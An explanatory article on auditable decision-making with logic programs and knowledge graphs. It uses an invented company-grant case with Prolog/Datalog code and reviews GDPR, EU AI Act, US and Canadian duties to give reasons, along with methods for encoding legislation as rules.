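# Auditable reasoning with logic programs and knowledge graphs in business and government decisions

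## Facts, rules, knowledge graphs and reasoning trails

Auditable reasoning is a way of deciding cases by computer. An organisation writes its rules in a formal language and records the facts of each case, and a program (a reasoning engine, or reasoner) works out what follows. The engine records its steps so that someone who had no part in the decision can check it afterwards. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger report in *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System* that central banks, supervisory authorities and financial intelligence units have taken an interest for purposes including banking supervision and anti-money-laundering work. Their engine, Vadalog, came out of a collaboration between the Bank of Italy, the University of Oxford and TU Wien, and the Bank uses it on a graph of who owns which company.

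Most of the technique comes from logic programming, a branch of computer science that dates from the early 1970s. Knowledge graphs, which many organisations now use to store the facts, became popular more recently but draw on older ideas.

### A grant case

In an invented scheme, an agency offers grants to firms with fewer than 50 employees. A firm must count its own staff and the staff of every company it controls. It controls a company when it holds more than 50% of the shares, directly or together with companies it already controls. The agency excludes any firm with a recorded tax debt above 10,000 euros, unless the firm has a payment plan.

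Two firms, Alma and Dorn, apply for the grant. Alma has 20 employees. It owns 60% of Birk, which has 18 employees, and 30% of Corda, which has 15. Birk owns another 25% of Corda. Because Alma controls Birk, Birk's stake is added to Alma's own, which gives Alma 55% and therefore control of Corda too. The three companies have 53 employees in total, so the agency refuses Alma the grant. Dorn has 12 employees, no subsidiaries and no recorded debt, and the agency approves its application.

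The scheme is made up, but the definition of control is close to one in actual use. Baldazzi and colleagues define control in nearly the same words for the Bank of Italy's ownership graph, assuming that every share carries one vote.

### Facts and rules

A fact is a statement that the system takes as given, such as "Alma owns 60% of Birk". In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, it looks like this:

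```
owns(alma, birk, 60).
```

A rule is an if-then statement that lets the system derive a new statement from others. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, write the general form as "A if B1 and B2" and so on, with exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions. Logicians call this a definite Horn clause. A fact is then simply a rule with no conditions. A logic program is a set of facts and rules that an engine can query, and the whole grant scheme fits into a short one:

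```
% Facts
employees(alma, 20).     owns(alma, birk, 60).
employees(birk, 18).     owns(alma, corda, 30).
employees(corda, 15).    owns(birk, corda, 25).
employees(dorn, 12).

% Control
holds(X, Y, Y, S) :- owns(X, Y, S).
holds(X, Z, Y, S) :- controls(X, Z), owns(Z, Y, S), X != Y.
controls(X, Y)    :- holds(X, Z, Y, S), sum(S) > 50.

% Size
group(X, X)     :- employees(X, N).
group(X, Y)     :- controls(X, Y).
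headcount(X, T) :- group(X, Y), employees(Y, N), T = sum(N).

% Decision
excluded(X)   :- tax_debt(X, D), D > 10000, not payment_plan(X).
eligible(X)   :- headcount(X, T), T < 50, not excluded(X).
ineligible(X) :- headcount(X, T), T >= 50.
ineligible(X) :- excluded(X).
```

Capital letters are variables, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a percent sign starts a comment. For each firm (or pair of firms) in the conclusion, `sum` adds up one number for every way of matching the conditions. Its syntax varies between engines.

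The three control rules follow those of Baldazzi and colleagues. `holds(X, Z, Y, S)` means that X commands S percent of Y through Z; for a direct stake, Z is Y itself. The rules need Z because a logic program keeps each fact only once, however often it turns up. If X controlled both Alma and Birk, and each owned 25% of Y, then without Z the two stakes would be the same fact, and the sum would be 25 instead of 50.

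### Working backwards and working forwards

Prolog works backwards from a question. Given `eligible(dorn)`, the engine looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, replaces X with `dorn`, and turns the conditions into new questions, which it takes from left to right. A question is settled when it matches a fact. When nothing matches, the engine goes back to the last point where it had another rule to try and tries it. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, count this depth-first search among the defining features of Prolog. Suppose the engine has already found Dorn's headcount of 12, so that only `not excluded(dorn)` remains. It tries to show that Dorn is excluded by looking for a tax debt. It finds none, so the attempt fails and the engine treats `not excluded(dorn)` as true. This step is called negation as failure, and it rests on the closed-world assumption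 that anything the system has not recorded and cannot derive is false.

A plain Prolog system would loop forever on the control rules as written. To list the companies Alma controls, the engine must first list the stakes Alma commands, but the second `holds` rule makes it start by finding the companies Alma controls. Sergot and colleagues had already warned that Prolog sometimes falls into infinite loops. Some Prolog systems now avoid this with tabling, which departs from pure depth-first search, but Datalog is a more natural fit for rules like these.

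Datalog is a simpler relative of Prolog whose statements contain only plain names and values, with no nested structures, and its engines commonly work forwards from the facts. The engine applies every rule whose conditions match, adds the conclusions to the store, and repeats until a round produces nothing new. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues call this materialisation in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020). Starting from the seven facts above, the engine first records the direct stakes and concludes that Alma controls Birk, because it owns 60%. That conclusion triggers the second `holds` rule, which counts Birk's 25% of Corda as Alma's. Alma's stakes in Corda then add up to 55%, so Alma controls Corda too. Corda owns nothing, so the chain ends there. The engine then adds 20, 18 and 15 to reach 53.

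The engine has to finish applying the control rules before it counts employees. When it has found Birk but not yet Corda, the group it has found for Alma has 38 employees, and an engine that tested the size limit then would find Alma eligible. The sum inside the control rule is safer, because a total of shares can only grow as the engine finds more of them, so once it has passed 50% it stays above 50%. Baldazzi and colleagues rely on such sums, which they call monotonic aggregates. Plain Datalog has neither these sums nor the comparison with 50%, so they had to build both into Vadalog.

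Backward search does only the work needed to answer one question. Forward derivation draws every conclusion, including ones nobody thought to ask about. Hogan and colleagues caution that this can make the store too large to manage. When the grant program is run forwards, it derives that Birk is eligible with 18 employees and Corda with 15. The scheme makes a firm count its subsidiaries' employees but not its parent's, so Alma's group could apply through a subsidiary. The agency may want this, but more likely nobody noticed. Sergot and colleagues saw logic programs as a way to test rules for such effects before they come into force.

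### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is still disputed, and they define it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent the relations between them. The term has been in use since at least 1972, but its current popularity dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph.

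A widely used format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Every RDF statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, as W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) explains. Written that way, with the prefixes that shorten the names left undeclared, the ownership fact becomes:

```
:alma :owns :birk .
```

The 60% has gone missing. An RDF predicate joins two things, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) allows relations among more than two only indirectly. The traditional workaround is to create a node for the shareholding itself and attach the owner, the company and the percentage to it. RDF 1.2, which reached the stage of a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, has a shorthand:

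```
:alma :owns :birk {| :percent 60 |} .
```

The bracket notation still relies on an extra node, which stands for this particular holding, points to the triple and carries the number. Labelled property graphs, another family of databases, put attributes directly on the arcs. Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid, in *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*, chose that model partly because they find RDF too scattered, because a program must gather a whole subgraph to collect everything about one real-world object.

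The main reason to use a graph, even though the Prolog clause is shorter, is that the facts come from different places. In the grant case, the company register would hold the shareholdings, an employment register the staff numbers, and the tax office the debts. RDF names things with identifiers that are meant to be unique across the web, so if all three offices use the same identifier for Alma, an agency can combine their data by putting the triples together. The agency can also leave out unknown facts and add new kinds of relation later without redesigning tables.

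Combined data is of little use if the offices mean different things by the same word. An ontology is a formal statement of what the terms mean within some area of use. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an event. Under one ontology an event has exactly one venue, which excludes the Olympics, and under another it may have several. Both definitions are conventions, so neither is the correct one. The grant agency similarly has to decide whether a part-timer counts as one "employee" or half of one.

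Some definitions also let an engine derive new statements. If an ontology gives `owns` the range `Company`, the engine can conclude from the triple about Alma and Birk that Birk is a company. The declaration doesn't check whether entries are correct, which can surprise people. If someone mistakenly enters that Alma owns a car park, the engine will conclude that the car park is a company. Rules are still needed alongside such definitions, because the control test requires a running total of shares, which ontology languages can't compute.

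The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the main ontology language for RDF, uses an open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the graph may still be true. The absence of a recorded tax debt for Dorn therefore doesn't prove that Dorn has none, and the approval does not follow. The logic program above approves Dorn from the same data because it treats the missing statement as false. When an agency moves facts from a graph into a rule engine, it changes how missing statements are interpreted, which can change the decision.

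### From expert systems to the British Nationality Act

Programs that reason with explicit rules first drew wide attention in the 1970s as expert systems. One of them, the medical program MYCIN, could answer users who asked "why" or "how". The builders of these systems had to get the rules from specialists, who often could not explain how they reached their judgements. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, quoted by Sergot and colleagues, called this "the critical bottleneck" of artificial intelligence research. Law looked more promising because its rules already existed in writing. The lawyer Layman Allen had argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help in drafting legal documents, and in the 1970s a program called TAXMAN applied rules to American corporate tax law.

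The first version of Prolog was complete in 1972. Alain Colmerauer, one of its creators, wanted to automate conversation between people and machines. Robert Kowalski contributed the procedural reading of rules, which treats "A if B and C" as an instruction to show A by showing B and C. A decade later, Kowalski and his colleagues at Imperial College London applied the idea to a statute.

The team chose the British Nationality Act 1981. The act was controversial because it created new classes of citizenship, and they hoped a formal version might clear up some of the argument. It was also convenient because it was fairly self-contained and too new for courts to have interpreted it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December, roughly 150 rules, enough to cover the acquisition of citizenship, ran on a microcomputer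 with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team estimated that the complete act would need about 500 rules.

Under the first clause of the act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. The team first wrote this as a single rule with a handful of conditions. They then found that a later subsection depended on whether a person was already a citizen under an earlier one, so the rule had to include the date and the section under which the person acquired citizenship. Another section allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married, so "parent" also needed a date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error for existing legislation. They admitted that it was "largely a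 matter of luck" whether a change was easy or required a major rebuild.

Users consulted the program through a dialogue. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for when and where Peter was born, who his father is, and whether the father held citizenship at the right time. It then confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1.1 and, on request, shows the rule it used and the conditions that were met. For vague terms such as "good character", the simplest treatment was to give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

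The team claimed only that the approach was feasible, and had run a limited number of tests, mostly on the citizenship of real and hypothetical people. In *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, the research project COHUBICOL raises two objections that apply well beyond this program. First, the rules treat the act as if it stood alone, but other legislation and later judgments affect its meaning. Second, the program leaves vague terms to the user, who may read them differently from a court, and the court's reading prevails. Because the team had chosen a statute without case law, the experiment could not show how the method would handle a statute with plenty of it.

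The same group went on to formalise part of the Immigration Act 1971, a large company's pension rules and the regulations for government grants to industry. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) describes other projects that followed, most of them European, including Esplex in Florence.

### What a reasoning trail is, and who reads it

When an engine derives a conclusion from rules, the steps form a tree, and that tree is the proof. Méndez, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming*, describe how to obtain one from Nemo, a current Datalog engine: start from the derived fact and follow the rules back until only recorded facts remain. The proof of Alma's refusal has the refusal at its root and six recorded facts at its tips, namely three staff numbers and three shareholdings. (A credit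 score or other learned model, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, leaves no such tree.)

To show where the 25% came from, the agency needs provenance as well as the proof. Provenance is the record of each fact's origin, such as a dated extract from the company register. The agency also needs to know which versions of the rules, the engine and the graph were in use that day, because all three change. An RDF graph is a static snapshot, so adding or removing one triple makes it a different graph. A reasoning trail consists of the proof, the provenance of its facts and a record of these versions.

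Organisations keep other records that look similar. An event log lists what happened and when: the application arrived at 9:14, the system queried the register at 9:15, and the status changed to "refused" a second later. An auditor could learn from it that the agency refused Alma and who was logged in, but not the reason for the refusal. A data lineage chart shows which databases feed which others. It helps identify which databases might contain errors from a faulty register, but it is the same for Alma and Dorn because both applications went through the same systems.

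An explanation is an account of the decision for a particular reader. In a well-built system, a person or program writes it from the reasoning trail, with statements such as "Your firm counts 53 employees, because it controls Birk and Corda." Ferilli and colleagues insist that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the steps the system actually took. A plausible story composed afterwards may be sensible and still wrong. Most readers need something easier to follow than the raw proof. Méndez and colleagues watched 14 students repair a faulty Datalog program using drawn proof trees. All of them finished and most liked the tool, but the less experienced ones understood what the program did only after hints from the interviewers. The students had some connection to a university course on knowledge graphs, so a grant applicant is unlikely to do better.

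The case officer reads the trail before the letter goes out and needs to see which facts the decision depends on and whether any look doubtful. In Alma's file, the fact to check is Birk's 25% stake in Corda. Without it, Alma commands only 30% of Corda, counts 38 employees and qualifies for the grant. Alma's owner needs the same explanation in ordinary words and a way to dispute it. If Birk sold a fifth of its stake last month, Alma's total is now exactly 50%, which is not *more than* 50%, and the agency has refused the grant based on an outdated register entry.

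An auditor comes months later and has thousands of cases to review, too many to check by reading letters. The auditor needs trails in a uniform format that software can search, for instance to find every decision that relied on one bad register extract. The auditor also needs the old rules and facts intact to replay a case, which means running the same rules on the same facts to see whether the same decision results.

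A court has to decide whether the agency applied the law correctly, and a valid derivation doesn't show this if the rule misstates the law. The judge needs the passage of the scheme next to the rule that represents it, the name of whoever approved that interpretation, and some assurance that the agency recorded the reasoning trail when it made the decision rather than after the appeal.

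## What the law requires: reasons, records and review

An organisation's duties to explain and keep records depend on who the applicant is and how much a person took part in the decision. The most detailed European ruling so far came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had used automated scoring to rate her as not creditworthy enough. CK asked for the reasons under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. Yet the score it disclosed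 showed that she had very good credit.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that this answer broke the law. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had added nothing. CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the disclosed information. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires.

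In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the calculation is complex, and it must show her which of her data the company used. An algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because a person could not readily understand either. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. They derived the right to check the data itself from another part of the same article, the general right of access.

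If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian statute generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

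### Why a proof is not enough

The remark about describing every step applies directly to rule-based systems, because a proof describes every step. An agency that printed the proof of Alma's refusal and posted it to the applicant would give a complete and true account. But if the applicant were a person with rights under the GDPR, that would not be enough, and somebody would have to turn the proof tree into a few plain sentences.

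Those sentences have to match what the system did, because the duty concerns the principles "actually applied". An official who writes the letter from a general idea of the scheme may give a reason such as "equal weighting", which sounds reasonable but doesn't explain the result. With a reasoning trail, the agency can check each sentence against a step in the proof. Explicit rules also make it easy to follow the judges' suggestion about different data, because the agency can change a fact and run the rules again. Alma, for instance, would have qualified if its group had had four fewer employees.

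The part of the judgment on secrecy affects how an agency should store its trails. Alma's proof contains facts about Birk and Corda, and a proof in a benefits case might contain a partner's income. The trail should mark facts about other people so that a court can decide which of those facts to disclose. An agency that rents its engine or buys its rules from a vendor also needs a contract that lets it show the engine and the rules to a court.

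### Who can rely on the judgment

Alma can't invoke the GDPR here, because it protects people and Alma is a company. A sole trader could, if the decision was "based solely on automated processing". The decision falls outside that phrase if a case officer really weighs the file, but probably not if the officer only signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

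Alma would have to use national administrative law. In Germany, for example, section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an authority to give the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision, whether the applicant is a person or a company. A proof supplies the facts, but it supplies the legal grounds only if each rule cites the provision it represents and the rule is correct. In Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, the rule was wrong.

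### The AI Act: duties and dates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Three of the Act's articles relate to the reasoning trail.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the people responsible can spot risks and monitor how it runs. They must keep the logs for at least six months, but many appeals take longer than that. An event log that records no reasons could meet the logging duty.

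Article 13 of the AI Act requires the system to come with instructions and be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. This helps the case officer but does not directly help the applicant. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when an official made the decision based on the system's output, so it covers cases that the GDPR right does not. The applicant must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

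The act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the sections that contain Articles 12 and 13. For benefit decisions and the other uses listed in Annex III, these articles now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates, so this right has formally applied since August 2026.

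Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended act, a high-risk system that was in service before the postponed sections apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, this exempts every system now in use from everything except the act's outright prohibitions, including from Article 86. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also among the postponed sections. A court might give Article 86 some effect sooner, but for now a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR.

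### Does a rule-based system count as AI?

These duties apply only to systems that meet the act's definition of AI. The act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, gives grounds both for and against treating a rule engine as AI. It lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that enable inference, but it also states that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

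People wrote every line of the grant program without fitting any of it to data, and the program doesn't change in use, so on the plain words of the exclusion it is not AI. The European Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which lists expert systems and deductive engines as AI techniques, along with operations such as matching and chaining. Systems that follow fixed human-written rules are excluded when they use neither machine learning nor "logic-based inference". The examples are database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and software that averages survey results. On this reading the grant system is AI, because it goes further than these examples by chaining rules together to work out that Alma controls Corda. It also has enough autonomy, since the Commission treats an expert system as autonomous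 enough if it produces a recommendation from what a person enters.

This reading has the odd result that whether the act applies would depend on the choice of programming tool, even though that choice makes no difference to the applicant. A programmer could write the same control test as a loop in an ordinary database program and get the same 55% and the same refusal, but that version looks much more like the Commission's examples of software that isn't AI.

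The guidelines are also inconsistent. The European Commission lists expert systems as AI but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart. It lists search methods as an AI technique but puts a chess program that searches through possible moves among the systems outside the definition. For software used in mathematical optimisation, it suggests that many years of established use may indicate "basic data processing". On that test, Prolog's half-century of use would count towards classing it as basic data processing. The Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

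The 2026 amendment is a further sign that legislators expect some rule-based systems to count as AI. In it, the European Parliament and Council added a list of system types for the bodies that assess whether high-risk AI complies with the act, and gave "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" their own code. The list doesn't define AI, but the code would have little purpose if the exclusion covered every such system. An agency that uses a deductive engine to decide people's benefits would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

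The question makes no difference in Alma's case, because the system would not be high-risk anyway. The relevant entry in Annex III covers the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that assess companies' claims for cost reimbursement, since no natural person is applying. The same reasoning should hold for a grant to a company. The draft also excludes tax remission, on the ground that it isn't a benefit or service as such.

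Under the draft guidelines, the same engine would be high-risk if the agency used it for unemployment benefit. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system processes an application, checks it against external databases and decides whether the person is eligible, which is close to what the grant system does. A system that only recommends a result to a case handler is also high-risk. The draft may still change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish the guidelines.

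### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Companies also have a right to reasons, although larger ones have to ask for them. Alma would therefore be entitled to reasons from an American bank that refused it a loan.

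The reasons can be as short as "length of residence". The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. From such a notice, CK would have learned which factors mattered most, but not what would have changed the result. The factors must be the ones the lender actually considered, so American law also requires the reasons to be faithful.

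The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much consumer lending, addressed complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender can't use an opaque model as an excuse for vague reasons, or tick the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason is something else. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects, so a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

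### Canada's directive

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies whether or not a system counts as AI. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including rules-based systems and machine learning. A federal department that ran the grant program would have to follow the directive.

Before using a system, the department completes and publishes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on how much harm it could do. The duties grow with the level and include telling applicants about the automation, explaining and documenting decisions, and offering a way to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, so an applicant who wants a court to overturn a decision still relies on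 ordinary administrative law.

### From duties to records

Alma could invoke only one of the duties below, the one in national administrative law. An agency that expects to use the same engine for decisions about people should plan for all the European duties, some of which require records that a reasoning trail does not contain.

| Duty | Evidence needed | Part of the reasoning trail that supplies it |
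|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | The facts and rules behind this decision, and ideally what would have changed it | The proof; the recorded rule version allows a test with other facts |
| Let people check their data (GDPR) | Each fact about the person, with its source | Provenance |
| Give disputed material to an authority or court (GDPR) | The full record, with secrets and other people's data marked | The whole trail, including rule and software versions |
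| State the main factual and legal grounds (national law, such as Germany's) | The facts relied on and the provision behind each rule | The proof, if the rules cite their provisions |
| Log events (AI Act, Article 12) | An automatic record of the system's operation | None; this needs a separate event log |
| Let staff interpret the output (AI Act, Article 13) | Instructions for use, including the system's limits | The proof helps with single cases; the instructions are separate |
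| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The grounds, and what the official and the system each did | The proof gives the grounds; the official's part needs its own record |
| Give the principal reasons for refusing credit (US) | The factors the lender actually considered | The conditions in the proof that led to the refusal |
| Explain and document decisions, and assess impact (Canada) | The data and criteria used, the result, and a published assessment | The proof and provenance; the assessment is separate |

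## Writing a law or policy as rules

A rule can cite the right provision and still misstate it. Whether a system follows the law depends mostly on how people turn the text into rules before it handles any case. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure they developed on Australian copyright law, and other projects have added useful practices.

### From text to code

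The team first decides which version of the text to encode. An application from March may fall under different wording from one made in June, so each rule must include the dates between which it applied.

Next, the team lists the terms in the text and agrees on a name for each. For the grant scheme these would include "firm", "employee", "control", "tax debt" and "payment plan". The law leaves some terms vague, and Witt and colleagues' coders marked these with an asterisk to show that a person has to apply them.

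Before writing any code, the encoders interpret the clause as a court would. In Australia this means reading it in the context of the whole act, considering what Parliament wanted to achieve and, if the meaning is still unclear, applying the courts' customary presumptions about wording. Courts elsewhere interpret statutes differently, so this step has to follow local practice.

The encoders then work clause by clause and label each rule with its source. *Rules as Code Demonstration in SWISH and s(CASP)* is a good model. It uses s(CASP), a relative of Prolog, to encode a Singapore rule on when lawyers may take executive posts outside their own firms. Each clause comes with its original text, a note on the author's choice of how to represent it, and the code under a label such as `r34_1_a`. One clause bars posts in businesses that detract from the dignity of the profession, are incompatible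 with it or derogate from it. According to the note, the clause becomes three rules because s(CASP) has no "or", and the user has to say whether a business does any of these things because the law doesn't explain when one does. An agency's notes should also record which readings the team rejected and who approved the choice.

The team tests the rules by entering the facts of decided court cases and checking whether the program reaches the court's result. Witt and colleagues advise starting these tests before the coding is finished. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a stricter test, which compares rules with independent records of real outcomes, such as insurers' decisions, and applies the law in force on the date of each case. Earlier studies had used references such as the administration's own code, but an agency that checks its new rules only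 against its old software will carry over that software's mistakes.

A lawyer and a programmer should review the result together, because a programmer who tidies up a rule may change its meaning without noticing. A lawyer may also approve a rule that reads well without knowing that the engine could count Alma's employees before it has found Corda. According to a comment in the Singapore encoding, moving one condition to the bottom of the list "made the code run", and a lawyer would not know from the legal text that the order matters.

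### One clause, two readings

The grant scheme doesn't define "staff", which leaves open how to count part-timers. Suppose that eight of Birk's 18 employees work half-time. The encoder could write the clause in either of these ways:

```
% Clause 2, in force from 1 January 2026: "A firm must count its
% own staff and the staff of every company it controls."

% Reading A: each person counts as one.
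headcount(X, T) :- group(X, Y), employees(Y, N), T = sum(N).

% Reading B: a half-time employee counts as half.
headcount(X, T) :- group(X, Y), full_time_posts(Y, F), T = sum(F).
```

Under reading A, Alma's group still has 53 employees and the agency refuses the grant. Under reading B, Birk's 18 people fill 14 full-time posts, so the total is 49 and Alma qualifies. A court could accept either reading. Reading A follows the ordinary meaning of the word, but reading B arguably fits the purpose better, because a firm with many part-timers is smaller than one with the same number of full-time staff, and the EU's own definition of small businesses counts part-timers as fractions.

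The agency has to pick one rule, write down why and remove the other. If both rules stay in the program, the engine derives two headcounts for Alma and concludes that it is both eligible and ineligible.

Some choices are easier to miss. The original grant program excludes a firm when `tax_debt(X, D), D > 10000` holds, which tests each debt separately. A firm that owes 6,000 euros in VAT and 6,000 in payroll tax passes, although it owes 12,000 in total. Writing the rule in the shortest way settled whether the limit applies to each debt or to the total, a legal question that nobody had asked.

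### How far encoders agree

Witt and colleagues measured how much such choices vary. In late 2020 they asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair use of a work for research or news reporting. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on names for the key terms, then worked alone on other sections. A program counted the terms and rules that each pair of files shared.

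*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a 2025 follow-up, used most of the same provisions. Its coders were eight law students in Dhaka, split into two groups of four. They learned to build every term from fixed patterns such as subject, predicate and object. The groups encoded some sections with the researchers monitoring them and the rest independently.

| Coders | Same terms, as written | Same terms, after matching | Same rules, as written | Same rules, after matching |
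|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two student groups, working independently | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two student groups, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The "after matching" columns give the figures after the researchers evened out differences of wording. These figures probably still understate the agreement, because they compare the code and not its results. For example, two assistants wrote valid, equivalent code in different ways for a right that covers works "other than a computer program". One wrote a single rule with a negative condition, and the other wrote a general rule, an exception and a statement that the exception overrides the rule.

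Other differences affected the legal meaning of the rules. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several. An Australian court had considered research and study separately. Where the act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, two assistants wrote obligations and one did not.

The monitored students' near-perfect score in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) is hard to interpret because the same researchers were watching both groups. When the groups worked independently, most of their rules still differed. Both experiments were very small, and encoders who agree may share a mistake. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that the proper standard would be the authentic interpretation of the law, which only the courts can give.

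Disagreement between two encodings is still a useful warning, so an agency could have two people encode its most important clauses separately, run both versions on the same cases and send every difference in results to a lawyer.

### What a lawyer can check in each language

Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, argues that lawyers can read and review logic programs more easily than ordinary software. Like logic programs, statutes mostly state what follows from what, so the code can keep the structure of the text. A lawyer can then compare each clause with its rule, and an amendment to one clause should need only one change in the code. But when Sergot's team wrote the British Nationality Act as rules, one section on legitimacy forced them to change every rule that mentioned parents.

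In Prolog, a lawyer has to learn some punctuation and a little about how the engine searches. Logical English removes the punctuation. The tax-debt exclusion would read roughly like this:

```
a firm is excluded from the grant
if the firm has a tax debt of an amount
and the amount is greater than 10000
and it is not the case that
    the firm has a payment plan.
```

Software translates such sentences into Prolog or s(CASP). Sartor, Dávila and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Logical English and s(CASP)*, used Logical English for an EU directive that gives suspects a right to translated documents. Their system links the steps of an explanation to the rule and to the legal text. They say readers need no technical training but report no test with such readers. The plain wording can also mislead. The software translates "It is not the case that the person understands the language" as negation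 as failure, so the sentence holds whenever the system can't show that the person understands, even if the person does.

Blawx lets a lawyer build rules on screen from blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces, and it turns them into s(CASP). Blocks won't fit in the wrong place, which prevents syntax errors but doesn't stop the lawyer from misreading the law. COHUBICOL's *Blawx* notes that the project, led by Morris, calls the tool a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

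Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, puts the code next to the text of the law so that a reviewer can read each article with its translation. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) showed lawyers code containing a deliberate bug. They asked whether the lawyers could understand the code and whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law says and nothing more. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, the lawyers' replies were significantly more positive. The researchers concede that the study lacked scientific rigour, and more positive replies don't show that the lawyers could find the bug.

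Decision tables are the easiest to check completely. The final grant decision fits into four rows:

| Fewer than 50 employees? | Tax debt above 10,000 euros? | Payment plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Either | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

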